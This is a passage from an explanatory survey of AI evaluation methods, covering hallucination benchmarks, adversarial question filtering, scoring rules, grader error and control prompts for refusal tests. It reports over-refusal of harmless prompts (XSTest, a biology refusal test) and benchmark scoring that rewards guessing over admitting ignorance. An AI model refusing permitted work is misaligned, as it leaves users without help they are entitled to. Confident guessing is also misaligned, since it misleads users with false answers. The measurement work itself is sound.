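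Scores on the repaired set have risen quickly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% accuracy, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Haas and colleagues point out that models with search tools get almost everything right, so the test is of little use for evaluating a product that looks things up.

The same 1,000 questions can also measure different things depending on the instructions. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports that, in the research institute's own runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions when given no further instruction, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for errors, and it retired the older scores. The average share of questions that models declined fell from 15% to under 1%. The new scores are a cleaner measure of knowledge,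 but they no longer show whether a model would make up an answer without being told to guess.

### AA-Omniscience and FACTS Parametric

Newer sets of short questions rely less on human writers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources, then filtered and revised them. For instance, it added the court and the year to a vague question about a case on contract damages. It deleted a question about when a page of software documentation was last edited, because the answer depended on the source and not on knowledge of the subject. To make sure the set was hard enough, Jackson and colleagues tested each question on models from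 many developers.

An agent can add topics or update questions much faster than human annotators. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that using one model to write, filter and revise the questions could bias the test if the wording suits other models in the GPT-5 family. They propose using several models in future.

When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, no model answered more than 39% of the questions correctly. Only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones, even though they were instructed to admit ignorance rather than guess. A later version of the leaderboard had Claude Fable 5 in first place with 65% accuracy. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, and the benchmark now has 3,000. On the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong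 answers among all replies that were not correct, and two Gemini 4 models have the lowest, at 4%.

Most models score lower on the new version than on the old one, which the company attributes to the change in questions. The rise from 65% to 79% probably understates the progress between the two Claude models, since the newer one took a harder test.

Cheng and colleagues started FACTS Parametric, the part of FACTS that tests memory, from questions that interest many users. Popular questions tend to be easy, so they chose those on the least common topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to search, proposed an answer to each question, and they kept only questions whose answers Wikipedia supported. They then gave these questions to five open-weight models without search and kept only those that all five got wrong. Three human annotators checked each remaining question and answer, which left 2,104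 questions. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76% correctly and GPT-5 answered 56%.

Those figures don't estimate how often the models answer users' questions correctly. The questions began as things people want to know, but Cheng and colleagues removed common topics and every question that at least one of the five models could answer. Accuracy on the original questions was presumably much higher.

### What filtering against a model does to scores

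SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric all use adversarial filtering, which means keeping questions that one or more chosen models answered wrongly. SimpleQA requires at least one of four models to fail, while FACTS Parametric requires all five of its models to. Suppose each model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent. The question would then have a 94% chance of meeting SimpleQA's rule and a 3% chance of meeting FACTS Parametric's.

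Filtering can create a large gap between equally good models. Suppose models A and B each answer 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are independent. A gets 100 questions wrong, and B answers 90 of those correctly. If a builder keeps only A's 100 errors, A scores 0% and B scores 90%. Other filters give other results:

| Questions kept | Number | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
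| All | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Those A got wrong | 100 | 0% | 90% |
| Those A or B got wrong | 190 | 47% | 47% |
| Those A and B both got wrong | 10 | 0% | 0% |

Filtering against both models treats them equally, but it still makes each look much worse than it is. It also gives an advantage to any model that wasn't used in the filtering. An equally good model C, whose errors are independent of theirs, would score about 90% on every row.

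Real models' errors are correlated because the models learn from much of the same text and tend to miss the same obscure facts. If B is right on 20% of the questions A gets wrong, the filter creates a gap of 20 points between the two models instead of 90.

To check whether the filtering had made SimpleQA hard only for OpenAI's models, Wei and colleagues tested Claude models, which had played no part in the filtering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-4o, so the questions weren't hard only for OpenAI's models. But the check doesn't show how far ahead GPT-4o would have been on unfiltered questions.

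SimpleQA Verified offers some evidence that filtering can change a ranking. GPT-4o, one of its three filter models, scored 3.5 points lower than on the original SimpleQA. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, successors to another filter model, lost 4.4 and 4.0 points. OpenAI's o4-mini gained 2.9, so Claude Sonnet 4 went from 2.6 points ahead of it to 4.7 points behind. Haas and colleagues also changed the mix of topics and corrected answers, and either change could explain part of the reversal.

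FACTS Search, which tests models with a search tool, shows a similar pattern. Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. That model ranked ninth of 15 on FACTS Parametric but last on FACTS Search. It may be bad at searching, but the filter may also have lowered its rank, because other models may have been able to answer some of the remaining questions without searching.

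For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues used open-weight models as the filter to avoid disadvantaging any of the commercial models they planned to rank. This is sensible, but an open model may have the same knowledge gaps as a commercial model from the same developer.

A filtered set, like a refusal test built from past failures, can make a model appear to improve when it hasn't changed. Suppose a model always answers 850 of 1,000 questions correctly, never answers 50 correctly, and has an even chance on each of the other 100. It scores about 90%. The roughly 100 questions it gets wrong on one run will be the 50 it never answers correctly and about 50 others that it happened to miss. If a builder keeps only those questions and runs the same model again, it will answer about half of the second group correctly, and its score will rise from 0% to about 25%.

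### Writing new questions for every test

Bang and colleagues avoid adversarial filtering in HalluLens and generate new questions each time they run the test. Their main concern is that later models will train on any fixed set available online and memorise its answers.

One version of the short-question test starts with 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia pages, sorted into ten bands by how central each page is in Wikipedia's network of links, a rough measure of how often the topic appears in training data. It takes 500 pages from each band and one section from each page. A language model writes a question about the section, then answers it from the text in a separate step. The test excludes questions that the text can't answer or whose answers run to more than ten words. The result is 5,000 questions, and in a sample that the test's developers checked, 97.2% of the reference answers were correct.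 SimpleQA estimates about the same accuracy for its own answers, but it took far more human work to build.

Bang and colleagues repeated the test three times with different questions to check whether the results were stable. The results had an average standard deviation of about one percentage point, and the models stayed in roughly the same order. For a rate near 50% on 5,000 questions, chance alone produces a standard error of 0.7 points, so generating new questions seems to add little noise beyond sampling error.

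Changing a test's questions regularly makes published results harder to compare, because two laboratories that run the test in different months will use different questions. A one-point difference between their results would be meaningless. The laboratories could solve this by running all the models they want to compare on the same version of the test and publishing the questions afterwards.

Regeneration also works only where a model can produce reliable reference answers. Bang and colleagues used existing fixed sets for their document tests because a model writing the reference answers might itself misread the document.

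### When to trust a rate and when to trust a ranking

An absolute rate is meaningful when the builder drew the questions from a known population without regard to how any model answered them. HalluLens comes close, because its short-question result estimates how a model does on machine-written questions about good Wikipedia pages, with ten bands of prominence weighted equally. Few users ask questions in those proportions, but someone who knew their users' proportions could reweight the bands. GPT-4o's 61% error rate on SimpleQA doesn't estimate its performance on any known population of questions, because annotators had to keep writing until at least one OpenAI model failed.

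Faulty reference answers also limit the accuracy a model can score. If 3% of them are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 97%. This hardly matters when models score 40% or 55%, but it makes a claim of 99% accuracy on such a set suspicious.

A filtered test set can still rank models fairly if none of them, and no close relative, was used as a filter, and if the gaps between their scores are too large to be explained by chance or faulty answers. By this standard, Gemini 3 Pro's lead of about 20 points over GPT-5 on FACTS Parametric is good evidence that it knew more of the obscure facts in Wikipedia. A three-point gap on SimpleQA Verified between a model used as a filter and one that wasn't would not reliably show which model knows more.

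Builders answer complaints about filtering with the strong argument that easy questions can't separate strong models. Suppose only 5% of users' questions are hard, and models A and B both answer all the easy ones correctly. A answers 60% of the hard questions correctly and B answers 80%, so their overall accuracies are 98% and 99%. On 1,000 questions drawn at random, the standard error of the difference is about half a point, so the one-point gap could easily be chance. On 1,000 hard questions, the gap is 20 points with a standard error of two, which shows clearly that B is better.

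The hard-set scores of 60% and 80% don't measure how often the models are wrong in practice. A builder can work that out by recording what share of questions the filter removed and how each model did on a sample of them. Model A's overall accuracy is 95% × 100% + 5% × 60%, or 98%. Without that record, a reader can't tell whether a model with a 40% error rate on the hard set gets two in five of users' questions wrong or one in 50.

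## How answers are graded and turned into a rate

A grader labels each of a model's answers to a test, and a scoring rule turns the labels into a number. Two scoring rules can rank the same models in opposite orders, and a grader that is right 98% of the time can make a small failure rate appear nearly three times as high as it is.

### Four scoring rules for factual questions

Suppose a test has N questions. A model gets c of them right, p partly right and i wrong, and it abstains on the other a. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of all questions that the model gets right:

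accuracy = c / N.

SimpleQA's combined score, the F-score, is the harmonic mean of accuracy and c / (N − a), the share right among attempted questions. The harmonic mean is a kind of average that stays close to the lower figure, and here it simplifies to

F = 2c / (2N − a).

For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues subtract wrong answers from right ones. Their Omniscience Index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the Net Score, runs from −100 to 100:

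index = 100 × (c − i) / N.

Their hallucination rate leaves fully right answers out of the denominator:

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

A partly right answer (such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8) counts the same as an abstention in the index and the hallucination rate.

Here are two invented models on 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, abstained | 40, 48, 12 | 16, 22, 62 |
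| Accuracy | 40% | 16% |
| F-score | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Omniscience Index | −8 | −6 |
| Hallucination rate | 80% | 26% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of answers given | 55% | 58% |

Model A does better on accuracy and F-score, and model B does better on the index and the hallucination rate. A gives more than twice as many right answers as B, but also more than twice as many wrong ones, so the choice between them depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k points, A scores 40 − 48k and B scores 16 − 22k. They tie when k is about 0.92. The index uses a k of 1, just past the tie, which is why B's lead is so small. Someone looking up drug doses might set k at 5. B would then score −94 and A −200, but a model that always abstained would beat both with a score of zero.

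The invented models are close to two real ones. In the original AA-Omniscience results, GPT-5 at high effort had 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had 16% and 26%. Jackson and colleagues call Haiku the more reliable type of model and suggest it for software that can pass hard questions to a search tool. That makes sense, because a model has to recognise a gap in its knowledge before it can look something up. But the last row of the table shows that model B is slightly more likely than model A to be wrong when it does answer, so it is not more reliable in every sense.

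Model A's hallucination rate of 80% means that it gave a wrong answer to 80% of the questions it did not answer correctly. The term "hallucination rate" can be misread as the share of a model's answers that are false, which for Model A is 55%. Model A gave wrong answers to 48% of all questions.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose model B learns the answers to 40 of the 62 questions on which it abstained. It now has 56 right answers and 22 abstentions, and still has 22 wrong answers. Its hallucination rate nevertheless goes from 26% to 50%, because the denominator, wrong answers plus abstentions, falls from 84 to 44. It is therefore safest to compare hallucination rates between models with similar accuracy.

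The F-score has the opposite weakness, since it can hide a large difference in how often models give false answers. On SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues measured F-scores of 28.3 for Claude Opus 4 and 28.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a scale of 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4 got 19% of the questions right and 16% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 28% right and 69% wrong. The Omniscience Index's formula would give Claude a score of about 3 and Gemini about −41.

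No single number avoids this kind of problem. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would score 0 on their index, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. They consider this rare in practice, since the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions. Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall Intelligence Index, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. Under those weights, model A would score 5.0 points, model B 5.3, and a model that always abstained 5.0.

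### Whether accuracy scores encourage guessing

Accuracy scoring gives a wrong answer the same zero as an abstention, so a model with even a one-in-20 chance of guessing a town's founding year raises its expected score by guessing. Kalai and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the persistence of hallucination to this incentive, and Jackson and colleagues adopt their argument. Most benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining, which Kalai and colleagues argue reinforces overconfidence during post-training, the later stage of training in which developers shape how a model responds.

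The other rules set a higher bar for guessing. A guess raises a model's expected F-score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, which is 21% for model A and 12% for model B. The F-score therefore discourages only guesses that are unlikely to be right, and its threshold is lower for models that know less. A guess raises the expected Omniscience Index if it is more likely to be right than wrong. A guess can never lower the hallucination rate, because a wrong answer adds to the numerator and a right one shrinks the denominator.

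On FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 abstained on 1.9% of questions and GPT-5 on 13.3%. Accuracy over all questions was higher for o3 (57.0% to 55.7%), but GPT-5 was right more often when it answered (64.3% to 58.2%). A developer that cared only about its accuracy ranking would have had a reason to prefer o3's behaviour.

But scoring can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's models appeared on the same leaderboards as OpenAI's, and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 66% of SimpleQA Verified while o3 abstained on less than 1%. Developers evidently can train models to be cautious even when it lowers their accuracy scores. The argument also applies less well outside factual recall. Artificial Analysis (2025) accepts that attempts that might fail are useful in work such as writing new software features, where a user can run the code to see whether it works.

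One argument for scoring without penalties, as Epoch AI does when it tells models to guess on SimpleQA Verified, is that a penalized score depends on how a model interprets the instructions as well as on its knowledge. Jackson and colleagues tell models to answer only if they are confident. A model that interprets this as 90% sure will abstain on many questions where a guess would have improved its score under the index. Publishing the counts of right, wrong, partly right and abstained answers settles most of the dispute, because readers can then apply their own penalty.

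### Recent rates on AA-Omniscience

Hallucination rates now differ widely among leading models. In September 2026, before the benchmark's questions changed, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. The company said that this improvement did not reduce accuracy. If so, OpenAI made the model decline more often when it would have answered wrongly, without making it decline questions it could answer correctly.

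Claude Fable 5.1 moved the other way, with accuracy rising from 65.4% for Fable 5 to 67.2% and the hallucination rate rising from 63.6% to 72.6% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions that the model did not get right shows that wrong answers rose less as a share of all questions, from 22.0% to 23.8%. The extra right and wrong answers cancel out in the index, which is about 43 for both models.

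On the October version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest Net Score, 67. Its accuracy is 79%, so it answers about 12% of questions wrongly, and its hallucination rate is roughly 57%, give or take six points for rounding. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort, have hallucination rates of 4% but fall outside the top three on Net Score. Third place scored 64, so neither Gemini model can have an accuracy much above 65%. Fable 5.2 correctly answers at least an eighth more of the questions than either of them. When it doesn't answer correctly, it usually gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

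LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%. It is probably a very small model, since names like this usually give the size in billions of parameters, and it presumably achieves this rate by abstaining on nearly every question. A buyer who sorted the leaderboard by hallucination rate alone would see it ranked far above Fable 5.2.

### How grader errors change a rate

All of these formulas assume that the labels are correct. For a test of harmful responses, Chouldechova and colleagues show what happens when some are not. Let r be the true failure rate. The grader's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. Real failures make up a share r of all responses and acceptable ones make up 1 − r, so on average

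observed rate = TPR × r + FPR × (1 − r).

Suppose a system fails on 1% of prompts, and the grader flags 90% of real failures (its TPR) and 2% of acceptable responses (its FPR). In 10,000 responses, the grader flags 90 of the 100 real failures and 198 of the 9,900 acceptable responses. The measured failure rate is 288 in 10,000, or 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the flagged responses are false alarms. A system that never failed would still have a measured failure rate of 2%.

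The bias changes direction at higher rates. With the same grader, a true rate of 30% is measured as 28.4%, because missed failures outnumber false alarms. The two errors balance at a true rate of about 17%. The bias matters most for published refusal rates near 99%, where it depends almost entirely on the FPR.

Solving the equation for r gives a correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect diagnostic tests:

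r = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example, the corrected failure rate is (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or 1%. The denominator, which statisticians call Youden's J, measures how well the grader separates failures from acceptable responses. If it is zero, the grader flags both equally often and no correction is possible.

To use the formula, a tester has people label a sample of responses and compares their labels with the grader's. The sample must be large when failures are rare. If the grader flags 20 of 1,000 responses that people labelled acceptable, the 95% interval for the FPR runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%. With those limits, the formula gives a corrected failure rate anywhere from 0% to 2%. Estimating the FPR to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 labelled responses. For a very safe system, it may be easier to have people read every flagged response and a random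 sample of the rest.

### Equally safe systems with different scores

Using one grader for every system doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the grader may err more often on some systems' responses. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which systems A and B both have a true attack success rate of 0.50, and the grader labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured rates are still 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B, because the grader's errors lower A's rate and raise B's.

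Those figures imply the following error rates:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Grader's TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Grader's FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Observed rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Correcting with each system's own error rates brings both back to 0.50. A tester who pooled the labelled responses and used average error rates (a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23) would get 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B, widening a gap that should not exist. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the grader's performance separately for each system and each attack method.

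They also collect evidence that this happens in practice. The developers of one attack found that both of their graders often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, but rarely made such mistakes on other models. Other researchers found that models tend to favour their own outputs when grading. In HarmBench's results, attack success rates fell as models produced longer outputs, and Chouldechova and colleagues think grader error is a plausible cause. Another group's grader counted some responses as successful attacks although they contained only special tokens, the markers that models use internally to structure text. The group removed these responses from its results.

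All of this assumes an agreed definition of "failure". If the people who check the grader disagree about what counts as harmful compliance, its true and false positive rates depend on which of them the tester asks.

### How testers check their graders

SimpleQA's grader wrongly failed 15 of a human annotator's 1,000 answers, even though short factual answers should be among the easiest to grade. Models write longer and vaguer replies than annotators do, so Haas and colleagues looked for the replies that were hard to grade. They ran the SimpleQA grader ten times on each reply, at a high temperature so that its verdicts would vary, and read the replies on which the ten verdicts disagreed most.

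Some of these replies were right but added details or corrected the question. Others gave a number near the reference answer, such as saying that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon classified 180 stars an hour instead of 200. The grader was also inconsistent about whether a reply counted as an answer. Asked for the full name of a Colombian footballer, one model wrote that it could not find such a player and suggested possible reasons. A grader could count this as an abstention or as a false claim that the player doesn't exist, and the choice affects the hallucination rate.

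Haas and colleagues rewrote the grader's instructions to cover these cases. They added ranges to numerical answers, from no margin for small counts to about 5% for very large quantities. The grader now ignores extra information unless it contradicts the reference answer. If a reply lists several possible answers without settling on one, the grader counts it as an abstention, so a model can't gain by listing guesses. These changes are sensible, but the search that led to them would have missed any reply that the grader misjudged in the same way all ten times, because nobody would have read a reply that produced no disagreement.

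For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues average three verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked this method against a mixed panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, which ranked the models in the same order. This is reassuring about whether Gemini favours other Google models, but the graders could still share errors that shift every model's score.

Long answers are much harder to grade. FACTS Grounding tests whether a supplied document supports every claim in a long response. Cheng and colleagues compared 13 combinations of grading model and instructions with human labels on 320 responses. People judged 68 responses to contain an unsupported claim and 252 to be fully supported. The reported accuracy, precision and recall are enough to calculate how many responses each grader flagged.

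| Grader | Unsupported responses flagged (of 68) | Supported responses flagged (of 252) | Share graded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (chosen) | 33 | 42 | 76% |
| GPT-5 (chosen) | 46 | 69 | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, older instructions | 10 | 3 | 81% |
| A grader that never flags anything | 0 | 0 | 79% |

Cheng and colleagues chose two graders using a measure that gives equal weight to performance on supported and unsupported responses. They were right not to use overall accuracy, because the grader with the highest accuracy caught only 10 of the 68 faulty responses, and a grader that approved everything would have been more accurate than both of the graders they chose.

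Even so, the chosen graders make many mistakes. FACTS averages their scores, and together they have a TPR of 58% and an FPR of 22%. If those rates held for every model, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score only 78%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's leading score of 74% would be close to the maximum. A true difference of ten points between two models would shrink to less than four, so the five-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro could reflect a true gap of about 14 points. The gap could also come entirely from the graders, if they err more often on Gemini 3 Pro's style of writing. The TPR estimate is uncertain by about 12 points either way because it depends on only 68 responses.

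FACTS Multimodal, which asks questions about images, has a similar problem. Its grader flagged 78% of the responses in which people had found a contradiction, but only 63% of the responses it flagged contained one.

Changing the grader can also change a model's score. Jackson and colleagues chose a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade AA-Omniscience because it agreed with human grading better than GPT-5 and two open-weight models did. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the graders on three of its tests, including AA-Omniscience, with GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models' scores on the Intelligence Index changed by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points. But the index averages many tests, so a larger change in one test can have only a small effect on it. Fable 5 scored 40 on the Omniscience Index in June, and the September figures imply about 43. The new grader probably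 explains some of that rise, although rerunning the model might also have contributed.

### Claude Fable 5 and its substitute

A grader may correctly label an answer that came from a different model than the one being tested. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it put filters in front of the model to catch requests about subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, a flagged prompt never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own applications, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. API users got a refusal unless they had turned on an option to retry the prompt with Opus 4.8.

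The filters caught a good number of benchmark questions because many are about science. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded switches to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks in its Intelligence Index and 9% of AA-Omniscience questions. Anthropic had given an average of less than 5% of sessions in ordinary use.

Testers handled the questions that the filters flagged in three ways. Let f be the share of questions flagged, x Fable 5's accuracy on the rest, and y Opus 4.8's accuracy on the flagged ones. The last column assumes that f is 9%, x is 70% and y is 50%.

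| Treatment of flagged questions | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blend in the substitute's answers | (1 − f)x + fy | 68.2% |
| Count them as failures | (1 − f)x | 63.7% |
| Report them apart | x, with f and y alongside | 70% |

Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5's and Opus 4.8's answers together. The combined score describes what a customer gets with the retry option on, which is reasonable to measure, but it isn't a score for Fable 5 alone. On AA-Omniscience, the combined accuracy was 65%. Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions, so Fable 5's accuracy on the rest could have been anywhere from 62% to 71%, depending on how many Opus 4.8 got right.

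The testing company Vals AI published one set of scores that included the substitute's answers and another that counted refusals as failures. Its overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. If the two figures come from the same run, Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of the questions. The filters must then have flagged between 38% and 44% of the set, and Fable 5 must have answered at least 89% of the remaining questions correctly. The drop to 94th place mostly reflects the filters and is almost no evidence of how much science the model knows. But 55.56% is the relevant figure for a chemistry student who uses the API without the retry option.

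Agents' Last Exam, which sets long tasks for AI agents, reported separate results for the tasks Fable 5 handled alone and those where Opus 4.8 took over. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over and 22.0% overall, which implies that Opus 4.8 took over on about 15% of the tasks. The paper puts refusals at about 35%, so the two figures may be based on different counts. Separating the results took extra work because Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a log and not in the answer.

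*Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that the filters made it impossible to measure Fable 5's abilities directly. This is true of the flagged subjects, where a score for Fable 5 alone would require access that the public did not have. But testers could measure its abilities on the questions that reached the model, provided they compared other models on the same questions. The article also notes that Anthropic can retune the filters at any time, so even a blended score may go out of date while the model stays the same.

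On a hallucination test, counting the filters' refusals as abstentions would make a model look more honest. Suppose a model gets 65 of 100 questions right and 22 wrong, and abstains on 13. Its hallucination rate is 63% (22 of the 35 questions it didn't get right). If a filter blocks a random 9% of the questions and the grader records each block as an abstention, the expected rate falls to 49%, although the model is no better at abstaining when it would otherwise answer wrongly. A tester can prevent this by giving filtered questions a separate label and publishing their count, along with the results for the model and its substitute. Readers can then calculate whichever of the three scores they need.

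## Control prompts and comparison conditions

A system that refuses every request scores 100% on a test containing only harmful prompts, even with a perfect grader. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which generates new safety prompts, found a milder version of this problem in real models. Those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.836 (1 would mean identical rankings). *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* (tairc) reports a similar correlation of 0.878 for 25 models tested on OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with 600 harmful prompts for comparison. A high refusal rate on harmful prompts may therefore partly reflect general caution.

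Controls help rule out alternative explanations for a benchmark result. A positive control is a set of items on which the measured behaviour must appear if the test works, and a negative control is a set on which it must not. Matched prompts differ only in the feature under study. A baseline condition is the same test without the change whose effect is being measured, such as an attack or an altered document.

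| Control | Example | False explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Positive control | Requests that any system should refuse | The refusal rate is low because the system never refuses or the grader misses refusals |
| Negative control | Plainly harmless requests | The refusal rate is high because the system refuses everything or the grader sees refusals everywhere |
| Matched prompts | The same task with a harmless and a dangerous target | Refusal rates differ because the tasks differ |
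| Baseline condition | The same prompts without an attack | The attack succeeded only because the model would have complied anyway |

A failed control shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of a prompting method for ethical reasoning, gave four models 100 unsafe prompts that they should have declined. Anthropic's models directed users to support services without complying, but the grader labelled this as engaging with the request, so their measured refusal rate was low. The same grader could also miss refusals of harmless prompts, which would make a model's over-refusal rate look lower than it is.

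### XSTest

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the standard template for a test with controls. It measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts and uses 200 unsafe ones as controls. The safe prompts are divided into ten types of 25 prompts each, including words with two meanings, figures of speech and violence in video games. Röttger and colleagues made small edits to turn safe prompts into unsafe ones, for example changing "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program, to "kill a person". There are fewer unsafe prompts because some are counterparts to two safe prompts.

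They read and labelled every response themselves. These are the shares of prompts that each system refused outright:

| System | Safe prompts | Unsafe prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% | 61.5 points |
| Llama 2 without a system prompt | 14% | 97.5% | 83.5 points |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 23.5% | 22.7 points |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% | 77.9 points |
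| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% | 91.1 points |

Llama 2 with its original system prompt looks best on the unsafe prompts alone, and Mistral 7B looks best on the safe prompts alone. Mistral's low over-refusal rate is much less impressive given that it rarely refuses unsafe prompts either. GPT-4 has the largest difference between its refusal rates on unsafe and safe prompts. Of its 16 outright refusals of safe prompts, 13 were about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

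Röttger and colleagues conclude that models react to risky words regardless of the rest of the sentence. XSTest can't fully establish this, because all its safe prompts contain such words or phrases. Adding harmless prompts without them would show whether Llama 2 also refuses ordinary requests. Llama 2 probably doesn't refuse everything, though, since its refusal rate with its original system prompt ranged from 12% on some types of safe prompt to 96% on prompts with safe contexts, such as building a weapon in Minecraft.

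XSTest no longer separates leading models well. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores of 0.95 to 0.99 for models from six developers. With 450 prompts, the standard error of a score near 0.97 is about 0.008, so chance could explain most of the gaps between models with neighbouring scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which has results for 81 models, also marks the test as saturated.

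A high XSTest score is also weak evidence of how a model handles harder prompts. Grok-4 scored 0.97 on XSTest but only 0.40 on HarmBench. Röttger and colleagues had warned that passing XSTest does not establish a general strength, although failing it reveals a weakness. They also cautioned that the unsafe prompts were included mainly to validate the results on the safe ones.

*SSP-Bench* found a weak negative correlation (−0.163) between models' results on XSTest and on its own over-refusal test, and suggests that XSTest measures a different aspect of over-refusal. Saturation could also explain the weak correlation, because chance strongly affects rankings when all scores are near the maximum.

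Newer tests still combine safe and unsafe prompts. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) has 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts, and uses the unsafe ones only to check that the models work properly. Other researchers leave out XSTest's unsafe prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of training models to refuse more selectively, calculates over-refusal from the 250 safe prompts alone. Its grading software also counts a reply as a non-refusal if it can't find a verdict in the grader's output, so if this happened on every reply, the over-refusal rate would be a perfect 0%. However, the study separately reports refusal rates on 1,539 prompts that deserve refusal and 1,539 that don't, which is a safeguard because a broken grader would give 0% on both.

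### The biology RefusalBench

Weidener and colleagues combined several controls in their May 2026 test of protein-design prompts. The 141 prompts form 47 matched triples. Each triple applies the same kind of task to three targets: a human protein with no known security risk (benign), a protein from a dangerous pathogen (borderline), and a protein from a more tightly controlled pathogen or a toxin (dual-use). One triple uses a human protein, a tuberculosis protein and a staphylococcal toxin.

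Across the first 18 models tested (the researchers added a 19th later), the combined rate of direct and indirect refusals was 20.0% for benign prompts, 33.6% for borderline ones and 41.8% for dual-use ones. The mix of tasks can't explain the rise because it is the same at every level of risk. Prompt length is also an unlikely explanation, since it didn't differ significantly between the levels.

The prompts aren't perfectly matched. In the published example, they name different design software, and the riskiest one describes its target as a "select agent", a US legal term for dangerous pathogens and toxins. A filter that only searched for that phrase would seem to recognise biological risk. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out a keyword explanation without testing reworded prompts.

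Individual models refused between 0.1% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 94.6% (Kimi K2.6) of the 141 prompts. To interpret these rates, the researchers added a positive control of 15 prompts that ask for procedures with an openly harmful aim and no medical or defensive purpose. They expected a well-aligned model to refuse at least 95% of the time, and eight of the 19 models did.

Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused in only one of 75 positive-control trials. These models hardly refuse anything, so their refusal rates of under 1% on the benign prompts aren't evidence of good judgement. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had a low overall refusal rate, 7.8%, but it refused in 96% of the positive-control trials, so the low rate can't be due to an inability to refuse or to the grader failing to recognise its refusals.

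The negative control, five triples that ask for code to analyse biological data, gave a less clear result. Weidener and colleagues expected almost no refusals on these prompts at any level of risk, but Anthropic's four models refused 27% of the benign ones, 35% of the borderline ones and all of the dual-use ones. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of the coding prompts overall.

By the researchers' own criterion, these refusals suggest a general sensitivity to biology. But Anthropic's models refused every borderline prompt that wasn't about coding, so the system evidently treats code differently from protein design. Coding prompts about dangerous pathogens also may not belong in a negative control, because a developer might have good reason to refuse them. Using only coding prompts about human proteins would have made a cleaner control.

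### Youden's J

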